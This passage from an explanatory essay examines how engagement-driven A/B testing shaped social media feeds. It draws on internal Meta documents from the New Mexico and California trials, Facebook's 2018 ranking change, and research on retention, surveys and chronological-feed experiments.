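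That answer is coherent, because a company that launches whatever raises a metric can forecast the metric without planning any particular change, much as a dairy farmer can forecast milk yields without knowing which cows will be born. But it also rules out the most innocent version of the selection view, in which nobody foresaw the direction of change. Instagram's managers wrote down that they expected people to spend 15% longer in the app within three years.

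Warnings reached people inside Meta from at least 2017. That year, employees discussed internal research on excessive use of Instagram, and Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, remarked that 1.3% of Americans spending 30 or more hours a week there "sounds like a lot". The researcher replied that it was a judgment call whether the group was big enough to justify a response. Lubin (2026), an expert witness for the state, recounts the exchange in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* and puts the group at about a million people.

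Several more documents appear in the New Mexico findings:

- Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that classed autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates as "addictive-like".
- A May 2020 presentation contained a diagram with arrows running from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.
- An August 2022 presentation on late-night use estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use.
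- A June 2023 presentation acknowledged that engagement terms drove the ranking of teenagers' feeds especially strongly.

The notification diagram is the most useful of these for the argument over intent, because whoever drew it understood the mechanism. Extra sessions were the reason to send notifications, not an undirected side effect.

Lawyers pick exhibits because they are damaging, so jurors do not see a random sample of a company's files. A memo shows that somebody wrote a sentence on a given date, but it is poor evidence of how many colleagues disagreed or how many other warnings led to fixes. One Instagram employee's message, "We're basically pushers", which Common Dreams (2026) quotes, is an opinion. Press accounts of the exhibits also conflict. Michigan Public attributes to Meta a line about winning teenagers by bringing them in "as tweens", while Common Dreams attributes it to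 a YouTube strategy memo. Most of the reported exhibits concern Meta, and much less is public about what YouTube's executives knew.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook's leaders chose to switch to a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), heard about its side effects and decided how to respond. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

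Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook's feed would favor posts that got friends and family talking over videos and articles that people took in passively. He presented this as better for users' wellbeing and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Internal documents also point to a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

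They also report that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. With these weights, the holiday photo from the earlier example scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50 and the complaint about cyclists scores 0.03 + 0.025 + 0.54 = 0.595. The complaint ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than about 18 likes.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage and sensationalism in response to the new ranking. One party in Poland told them the ranking had led it to go from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed this response, because a party has no reason to rewrite its posts for a feed that only a small part of its audience sees. The shift came after the launch, once everyone had the new formula. It fits the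 selection view well because nobody at Facebook had set out to make Polish politics angrier.

The record of fixes is mixed. Facebook's formula boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare, and staff found that such posts carried a disproportionate amount of misinformation. The company removed the boost for civic and health topics, and in April 2020 a team proposed removing it more widely. According to an employee's notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it involved a material tradeoff with meaningful social interactions (MSI). A Facebook engineering executive told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some way, which was why the company had an integrity team.

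Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that a Facebook employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook lowered the angry emoji's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

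### The companies' defense

At trial, Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, the Daily Journal reports. He also asked the jurors why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. In terms of the selection model, he was claiming that r is positive, meaning that changes that increase use also tend to help users. If he is right, the targets were reasonable and there was much less to warn about.

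Meta also points to its safety features. In September 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which have private profiles and other restrictions by default. Biedscheid accepted that Meta had made significant improvements during the case, and his order on problematic use largely adopts Meta's proposals. The improvements are weaker evidence of what Meta would have done on its own, because New Mexico had already sued.

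On causation, the companies' lawyers emphasized abuse in Kaley's home and her therapist never having recorded social media as a factor. Jurors had to find only that the platforms were a substantial factor in her illness, not that they created it. In New Mexico, Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who weighed clinical reports, surveys and studies together. He had to decide on the evidence available, so his ruling doesn't settle the question, on which researchers still disagree.

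Independent critics have focused on the word "addiction". Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argues that social media does not appear to be inherently harmful to children, and that lawsuits assuming it is will hurt the many people it helps. He relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority. Social media addiction has no blood test or agreed diagnostic criterion, much of the research relies on people's own reports, and many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had problems.

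Nesi argues that keeping the label narrow strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, so her position helps the companies less than it first appears. Lubin, the state's own witness, likewise thinks that attention to typical users has obscured severe effects on a minority. If both are right, the verdicts are harder to defend where they suggest an epidemic of addiction, but easier to defend where they concern the 1.3% in Mosseri's email. Effects on a group that small have little influence on a launch rule based on averages, unless the group's extra hours help a change pass.

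Higher courts might still reduce or overturn the verdicts, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. A California appeals court has already declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. But the internal documents will remain evidence of what employees knew, however the appeals end.

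### Who kept infinite scroll

A/B testing can only select features that someone has already thought of. Infinite scroll, in which more items load as the user nears the bottom of the page, is usually credited to the designer Aza Raskin, who built a version in 2006. He wanted to save people from having to click to the next page, and has since said he regrets it. Netflix introduced autoplay for the next episode in 2012, Facebook started playing videos without a tap in 2013, and YouTube made autoplay the default in 2015.

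An inventor's intention, which critics often cite as proof of design, explains only why a feature exists. Whether it survives depends on what the companies that try it measure. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, tested infinite scroll on its search results and dropped it because shoppers clicked fewer results and bought less through search, as its engineer Dan McKinley described in a 2012 talk. Social media companies, which judged changes to their feeds by use, kept it.

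Features also stay in a feed easily, because removing one counts as a change and has to pass the launch rule. Removing infinite scroll would almost certainly lower time spent, so the change would fail unless an executive overruled the metric. Selection therefore explains how infinite scroll became entrenched at companies like Meta. After the 2018 report called it "addictive-like", it also stayed because people who knew about the report left it in place.

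### When rivals end up alike

Biedscheid declined to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms. He noted that the whole industry uses them and that restricting Meta alone could damage its business unreasonably, and he left the matter to legislatures and the executive branch. According to PPC Land (2026), he also found the state's proposals on algorithms "vague and aspirational" and likely to conflict with the First Amendment.

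This similarity between rivals could result from selection or from cynical design. Companies that test on similar users with similar metrics should arrive at similar products, just as unrelated species evolve similar fins in the same water. But companies also copy one another deliberately. Instagram adopted disappearing Stories after Snapchat and short videos after TikTok, and its managers knew what they were copying and why it had worked.

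Cases where products differ are more informative. Etsy rejected infinite scroll because it judged the feature by purchases. WhatsApp is under the same chief executive as Meta's other products, yet it doesn't recommend content or people, and Biedscheid found that it did not contribute to the nuisance. Two examples can't prove much, and a messaging service differs from a feed in many other ways. Still, they suggest that what a product measures and sells matters more than the character of the people who run it. Those people choose the metric, so this explanation also involves a choice on their part.

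Competition limits that choice. In a 2024 survey in the court record, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram, so a company that made its feed easier to leave could expect to lose some users to a rival. People at the company still decide whether to accept that loss.

### What a refused fix shows

The April 2020 meeting is the best evidence for the choice view, because Zuckerberg heard about a harm, was offered a remedy and set a condition on it. But his condition was the launch rule, with MSI as the protected metric. He chose by the same criterion that the testing process applies automatically and that had produced the problem.

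Companies sometimes refuse changes for reasons other than engagement. One executive urged Meta to ban cosmetic filters that imitate plastic surgery, warning about body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on imagined flaws in their appearance. Zuckerberg called a ban "overbearing", Quartz reports, and Meta allowed the filters without recommending them. He said his reason was free expression. Jurors could doubt him, but it's impossible to tell from the decision alone whether he was protecting engagement or free expression.

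A delayed fix doesn't always mean the company chose the harm. If Facebook's leaders had been weighing anger against engagement, they would have wanted to know how much engagement the angry emoji was worth. When the company finally set the emoji's weight to zero, it lost almost no engagement. It had accepted a harm for about three years with no corresponding benefit, which looks more like a failure to check than a trade.

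Facebook's leaders could overrule a metric when they wanted to. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That weakens any suggestion that the company had no control over what its testing system favored. It also makes his later refusals to accept a lower MSI look more like a choice.

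The two views are compatible because they apply to different periods. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in New Mexico that Instagram is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. It is hard to believe that anyone at Meta wanted this, and the company would surely have launched the same recommender if this had never happened. The behavior was undirected until June 2019, when an internal assessment found that 26% of the accounts recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new connections, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. From June 2019 onward, lack of intent no longer explains why the recommendations continued. It matters which executives saw the figures, what fixes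 their staff offered them, and how much each fix would have reduced engagement.

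## The case that selection mostly served users

Many researchers who have worked on ranking with the companies doubt an assumption behind both accounts so far, that many of the changes platforms kept were bad for users. They accept that a feed sorted by predicted clicks will promote some junk, but they expect companies to notice, because executives care most about how many people come back.

Tom Cunningham makes one version of the argument in *Ranking by Engagement*. Cunningham, who co-wrote both industry workshop papers, reports that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but leaders would generally give up a significant amount of it for a small increase in retention. If so, a change that gains clicks by annoying people should lose in the end, because annoyed people stop coming.

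The argument also requires that people mostly come back to things they value. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at UC Berkeley and another co-author, made that case in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview with Hendrix (2024). Stray said that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. People also return because their friends or customers are there, whatever they think of the feed. But that applies equally to both groups in an A/B test, so it can't explain a difference in retention between them.

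Some company employees go further. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram's ranking aims to create value for users, not to keep them on the app as long as possible. A year earlier, Instagram's managers had forecast a steady rise in average daily use. That forecast is consistent with the stated aim if people spend longer on things they value more, which is the point in dispute.

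### Ranking compared with no ranking

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) studied this holdout group in 2020, when it included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) looked at viewing data from November 2021. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the results, people in the holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed.

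Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and after ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site. The gap was still growing when the test ended. In 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, people also spent less time on chronological feeds. Twitter's gap was still there after five years, so novelty can't explain the gap.

However, users who see more posts are not necessarily better off. Bandy and Lazovich also counted "marginally abusive" posts, such as insults and targeted cursing that broke no rule. Cunningham and colleagues put the share of these posts about 8% higher in the chronological feed. But suppose that one post in 100 is abusive in the ranked feed, and that a user there sees 100 posts a day. A similar user in the holdout group would see 62 posts, of which 0.67 would be abusive on average. The ranked feed would have a slightly lower share of abusive posts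 but still show the user about 50% more of them.

Huszár and colleagues point out that Twitter could not isolate the two groups, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had found and shared. The measured differences are therefore probably too small. Twitter also used the differences to improve its ranking, so the ranking withheld from the holdout group kept changing.

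The 38% figure is hard to use for judging years of launches because it covers every difference between a chronological feed and Twitter's 2021 feed. Most of the gain could have come from the first ranked version, and the many later launches could have added a lot, added nothing or reduced it.

### Two weeks against two months

Whether the launches themselves served users depends partly on whether short tests favor changes whose effects last. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked this at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They took 1,098 changed versions of the company's personalization algorithms, each tested for at least 63 days, and asked whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions.

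A regression, fitted to earlier data on the same users or to data from a similar test, predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 daily figures. Comparing the average prediction for the changed version with the average for the current one gave a forecast of the change's effect. The forecast and the actual 63-day result agreed about 95% of the time on whether the effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.

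The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so someone who predicted no significant effect for every change would have been right 79% of the time. The 95% may also be slightly high. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, 7.5 points more than the share of two-month results, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of the versions.

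Of the changes that a team would have shipped on the two-week forecast, 79% also passed at two months, and none had a significantly negative result. The team would have missed 35% of the changes that passed at two months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed gains. They conclude that short tests are probably the better choice, since cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many.

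The comparison favors short tests more than a fresh experiment would. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, and both results come from the same users, so they share random error. Users may also take longer than two months to lose trust.

The experts at the August 2026 workshop largely agreed with Netflix's conclusion. Sigerson and colleagues report that most did not see reversals as a prevalent concern. In a reversal, the long-run effect has the opposite sign to the short-run effect. The experts thought the public literature overstates reversals because reversals make more interesting papers. Microsoft researchers once looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none.

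The size of an effect can change over time. A Pinterest test of badges, the counters that appear on an app's icon, raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. The effects of ranking changes on social media often grow slowly instead. Participants said the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a seven-day test would capture only about 15% of it. This helps explain why teams base launch decisions on clicks and comments even when their bosses want retention.

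The participants also conceded that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies reserve long tests for their most important changes. Teams stop obviously bad changes early, so there is little data on their long-run effects. The participants said reversals are more common with aggressive monetization in games, certain pricing tests, and changes to signals of content quality or relevance. The last category includes many of the changes that critics of the feeds care about most.

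### When the short test is wrong

In three experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group | Higher activity by most metrics after 1 month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | More watch time than in the holdout group after 3 months |
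| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after 1 year |

An ordinary launch rule based on use would have made the wrong choice in all three cases, because the version that was worse by the company's own long-run measure looked better at first. Facebook would have dropped its filters, the most important of which targeted clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements). YouTube would have kept promoting tabloid videos.

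Two published accounts of YouTube's experiment differ. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender, wrote on YouTube's blog that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The workshop papers, citing a book that quotes Goodrow, give 0.5% as the early loss. In both accounts, YouTube came out ahead within about three months.

Meta's internal diagram linking fewer notifications to less time spent was therefore accurate early in the Facebook experiment but not after a year. Instagram later avoided the early loss as well. According to Meta (2022), its engineers stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them and instead estimated how much each one would change people's use of the app. Someone who opens the app every morning may well tap an alert, but would have opened the app anyway. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications,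 and engagement did not fall.

So companies can correct the errors of short tests, but only if somebody runs a long one and acts on it. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. Many optimize for the short term because it is more convenient.

The correction can have wide effects, though. A clickbait penalty applies every time a feed loads, and a better launch metric applies to every later test. Netflix had already computed its new metric for 257 tests when Chou and colleagues wrote about it. The calculation in which small losses add up over many launches assumed a fixed launch rule. If a company keeps revising the rule in light of long tests, the correlation r between a change's effects on engagement and on welfare could rise over time.

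### From clicks to watch time

YouTube is the clearest example of a company replacing its metric. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that the site would stop choosing recommendations by the number of clicks. It compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. The new method favored videos that people went on to watch. Goodrow recalls that views immediately dropped by 20%.

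YouTube's acceptance of that drop is good evidence that its leaders did not feel bound by the old metric. But the new metric, watch time, didn't measure welfare either. In a post for video creators, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that more watching meant more revenue. The company reported that watch time rose immediately, so it had exchanged one kind of use for another rather than giving up use for the sake of users.

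Goodrow later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Fortune (2019) describes another measure, "quality watch time", which was meant to reward videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public and to answer the charge that YouTube is addictive, though the company had not yet decided how it would work.

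### How quality signals and surveys enter the score

A quality signal gives an item the same score for every user. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) explains how the company built one. A team read thousands of headlines and marked those that misled the reader or withheld information needed to understand the story. Software then learned which phrases were common in the marked headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook lowered the ranking of links from sites and pages that kept posting such headlines.

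A survey signal depends on the viewer. The platform asks a random sample of people about posts they saw, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The ranking formula then gives this prediction its own weight, as it does the predicted chance of a reply.

Under X's 2023 weights, the complaint about cyclists scored 0.263 and the holiday photo 0.205. Suppose a survey model predicts a 35% chance that this user would call the complaint worth their time and a 60% chance for the photo. With a weight of 0.3 on that prediction, the complaint gains 0.105 and the photo 0.18. The totals are 0.368 and 0.385, so the photo ranks first. Any survey weight above 0.232 would also put the photo first.

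The predictions are weak; one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Still, five of the seven platforms at that workshop were already using such surveys. When Facebook added a "worth your time" prediction to the ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Using predictions from a less direct form of feedback, the small X that people press to dismiss a post, reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

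A survey's wording affects what it measures. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On a five-point scale most people choose four or five, so YouTube has offered options as high as "absolutely outstanding". Some former Facebook employees say that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the company used the survey partly to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

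*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey developed at Meta that asks people whether they would come back to the platform for similar content. The answers predicted who would return the next day better than clicks, likes or other surveys did, especially for people with little history on the platform. In a 14-day test, adding the predictions to the final stage of ranking raised engagement, retention and content quality. This supports the view that users and companies often want the same thing, but the survey asks about returning, which is the company's goal, so it can't show whether people wish they returned less.

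Pinterest has tried to get similar information from behavior. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that learns from what people look at again. The recommender improved long-term retention in a test on 24 million users. But when Pinterest made an earlier well-meant change, showing people more diverse recommendations, clicks and saves fell by more than 1%.

Companies add quality signals for reasons besides retention. Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and employees' own ethics. Goodrow writes that many advertisers refuse to appear beside videos that come close to breaking YouTube's rules, so YouTube loses ad sales when people watch them. After YouTube started demoting such videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to.

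### What a retention test would keep

Retention has the same weakness as watch time, because people also come back out of habit or temptation. Suppose the invented app tests two changes that each raise average days active by 0.2%, so the two would look the same in the company's results. The first makes search find the right person more often. The second adds a counter of consecutive days of use, and people open the app at midnight to keep a 200-day run.

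Longer tests would help only if the counter's effect wore off. Pinterest's badges still brought people back after the initial surge. Sigerson and colleagues cite them as a case where a short test pointed in the right direction, which is correct if the goal is daily active users. Meta's 2018 internal report listed count updates, a similar device, among "addictive-like" features.

Cunningham describes a similar division in content. Clickbait, spam, scams and misleading headlines get a lot of engagement but repel users over time, so a company that cares about retention has its own reasons to filter them out. Sensitive content, Cunningham's term for nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech, also gets a lot of engagement but typically attracts and retains users. Surveys don't reliably give companies a reason to filter it either, because platforms have often been disappointed to find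 that users feel fairly positive about content the company considers sensitive.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues describe an experiment run from outside the companies. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen participants for six weeks. These participants spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements and posted less toxic material themselves. Part of their time went to other social media. Six weeks is too short to rule out a reversal like the one in Facebook's filter experiment, which took between a month and two years to appear. Facebook also lost no activity when it set the angry emoji's weight to zero, so not all unpleasant content keeps users on a site.

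| Material or feature | Use in the first weeks | Use after months or years | Result of a retention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait, ad farms, tabloid-style videos | Higher | Lower | Dropped, if the test is long enough |
| Notifications of little interest | Higher | Lower | Dropped, if the test is long enough |
| Badges on the app's icon | Higher | Higher, by less | Kept |
| Partisan, sexual or hateful posts | Higher | Higher, by Cunningham's account | Kept |
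| Material that harms a small group of users | Little change in the average | Little change in the average | Kept |

People who think the process served users can fairly reply that if users seek out partisan and sexual posts, keep coming back for them and say in surveys that they like them, the feed is arguably serving those users, and any harm falls mainly on others. This argument is weaker for hateful posts, whose targets are often users too. It also doesn't cover what Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, calls the "car crash we can't look away from", a phrase that Social Media Today quotes from the company's overview of its signals.

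Companies often want less sensitive content because of advertisers, politicians and the press, even when keeping it would help retention. According to Cunningham, they don't want people to see them removing it, so they look for something correlated with it to reduce instead, and justify the change by citing retention or users' preferences. Outsiders who see a feed become milder may therefore have trouble telling whether the company was responding to its users or to its advertisers.

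Even a perfectly run test of retention would miss harm to a small share of users. Cunningham and colleagues note that what looks like a 1% change for everyone may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and that a feed full of diet videos may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. YouTube researchers have worked on this problem by trying to reduce the amount of unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users with the most exposure, rather than the average amount.

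The other is harm that comes through the people who make the content. Iyer told Hendrix that many publishers complained to Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Comparing groups of users can't detect this, just as it can't detect the Polish party's turn to negative posts, because if every newspaper on the platform became angrier, the holdout group would be reading angrier newspapers too.

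## Whether what raised engagement made users worse off

Whether years of launches helped or hurt users depends mostly on the sign of r, the correlation between a change's effect on engagement and its effect on user welfare. Mark Zuckerberg asked jurors why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Anyone who thinks r is negative has to explain how a person can use a product more while getting less out of it.

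### An impulsive self and a considered self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use snacking as their example. A guest who empties a bowl of chips may have loved them, or may be hoping the host won't refill it. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item without thinking, and a considered self, which cares about spending time well. They treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones.

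In the model, a user looks at one post after another. Each post is worth v on average to the considered self and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, the considered self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user leaves only when a post doesn't tempt the impulsive self. Each post tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

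A visit therefore consists of a stretch that the user wants, averaging 1/(1 − q) posts, followed by a stretch of scrolling past that point, averaging p/(1 − p) posts. This gives

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if a visit would have negative value on average.

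In this invented example, v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the considered self wants ten posts and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows the effect of raising the moreishness of the posts while keeping everything else fixed.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts wanted | Posts scrolled after that | Posts per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
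| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

If a change moved p from 0 to 0.75, an A/B test would show visits 30% longer, but their value would fall by 60%. A different change could make visits equally long by holding people's interest. With p at 0 and q at about 0.923, the considered self wants 13 posts and the visit is worth 6.5. In both tests, the company would see an increase from 10 to 13 posts per visit. It would also miss some real improvements. Because v does not appear in the formula for length, doubling the worth of every post would not make visits any longer.

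The table also bears on the argument that people who return to a product for months must be getting something out of it. In the model they are, since a user comes back only while the value of a visit is positive. But that value can fall from 5 to 1 without a single missed visit, and then the user quits all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. A company with millions of users has some near the point of quitting at any time, so a large test of retention would detect part of the loss.

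Moreish posts can also be better. Suppose that v rises linearly with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.7 when p is 0.5. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the visit from 10 posts to 11 and raises its value from 5 to 6. Beyond 0.5 the value falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the visit lasts almost 19 posts. A company that kept launching small increases in p would help its users at first and hurt them later, without changing its launch rule or seeing anything unusual in its results. This is a mechanism for the argument that r falls as a product matures.

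Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but mistakes their behavior for their preferences. In the model, raising engagement can therefore make users worse off without a profit motive, as the selection view requires. The model doesn't estimate how many real changes raise moreishness and how many raise quality. It also leaves out addiction in the medical sense, in which past use alters how much a person enjoys later use.

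*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that engagement and value can diverge even when users aren't impulsive. In the paper's model, a platform recommends two items at a time and counts how often the user picks one. Most users prefer popular items, and a few love niche ones. Showing two popular items every time gets the most engagement. For a patient platform, showing one of each until the user's choices reveal their taste lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' value by 53%. For a platform that cares only about the current visit, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises value by 29%.

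A launch rule that blocked drops in engagement would reject such a change if the test were large enough to detect the drop. Engagement ranking does not harm anyone in this model, but it forgoes a large benefit. The size of that benefit depends on the strong assumption that if one user in 100 loves niche items, those items are worth 99 to that user on a scale where a popular item is worth 1.

### What Twitter users thought of the posts they got

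To find out whether ranking gives people what they want on reflection, researchers can ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 American Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked, for each post, whether the user wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

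People rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But among political posts, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

| Share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressing hostility to the other political side | 38% | 46% |
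| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

The ranked feed raised the share of posts from the other political side the most, so it did not limit people to posts from those who agreed with them. But political posts in the ranked feed left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Across all topics, ranked posts made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also somewhat sadder, more anxious and happier.

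These ratings fit badly with a strongly positive r. Twitter's holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed, so ranking had greatly increased use, but the people using it wanted the ranked and unranked posts about equally. They wanted the ranked political posts less than the unranked ones.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, ordering the roughly 20 posts each person had rated by how much that person wanted to see them. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side remained. Breaking ties between equally wanted posts in favor of the less hostile one kept people just as satisfied without narrowing the range of views. Stated preferences are therefore a better guide than clicks to what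 people want, but people also want some things that are bad for others.

The audit covers ten posts per feed, on desktop computers, for a sample that was younger and more Democratic than the country. It is a snapshot, so it can't show whether people come to like or regret a feed over months. Predicted engagement also may not have been the only reason the feeds differed. Posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, while the next most amplified account gained 144. Musk had an enormous following, but a gap that wide makes it hard to treat the ranked feed as an example of ranking by engagement alone. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the ranked feeds, and the New York Times 394 fewer.

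### Turning the ranking off, and on

The largest experiments on ranking took place during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran them with researchers at Meta and reported them in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, Meta showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first and kept the usual ranking for the others.

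Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one cut the time participants spent on Facebook by about a fifth. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a research center at New York University, compares participants with the average American user. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than that average, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

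Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both platforms, but on Facebook people also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, hiding reshared posts on Facebook lowered people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly change polarization.

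Ranking by engagement raised use and cut exposure to untrustworthy sources, which counts against the idea that it makes every aspect of a feed worse. But attitudes toward political parties are a poor measure of how well off users are, so the lack of change in them is weak evidence about r.

Critics of the experiment's design have focused on what the control group saw. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the Facebook feed that were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

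Guess and colleagues found the share of untrustworthy content 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around the same time. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and were active throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but only about 22% less. This correction is rough because the two teams define "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly.

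Some Facebook employees have said that the company dropped the emergency changes for the sake of growth. If so, its managers expected the cleaner feed to reduce the number of users or their activity, as they would if r were negative for untrustworthy news.

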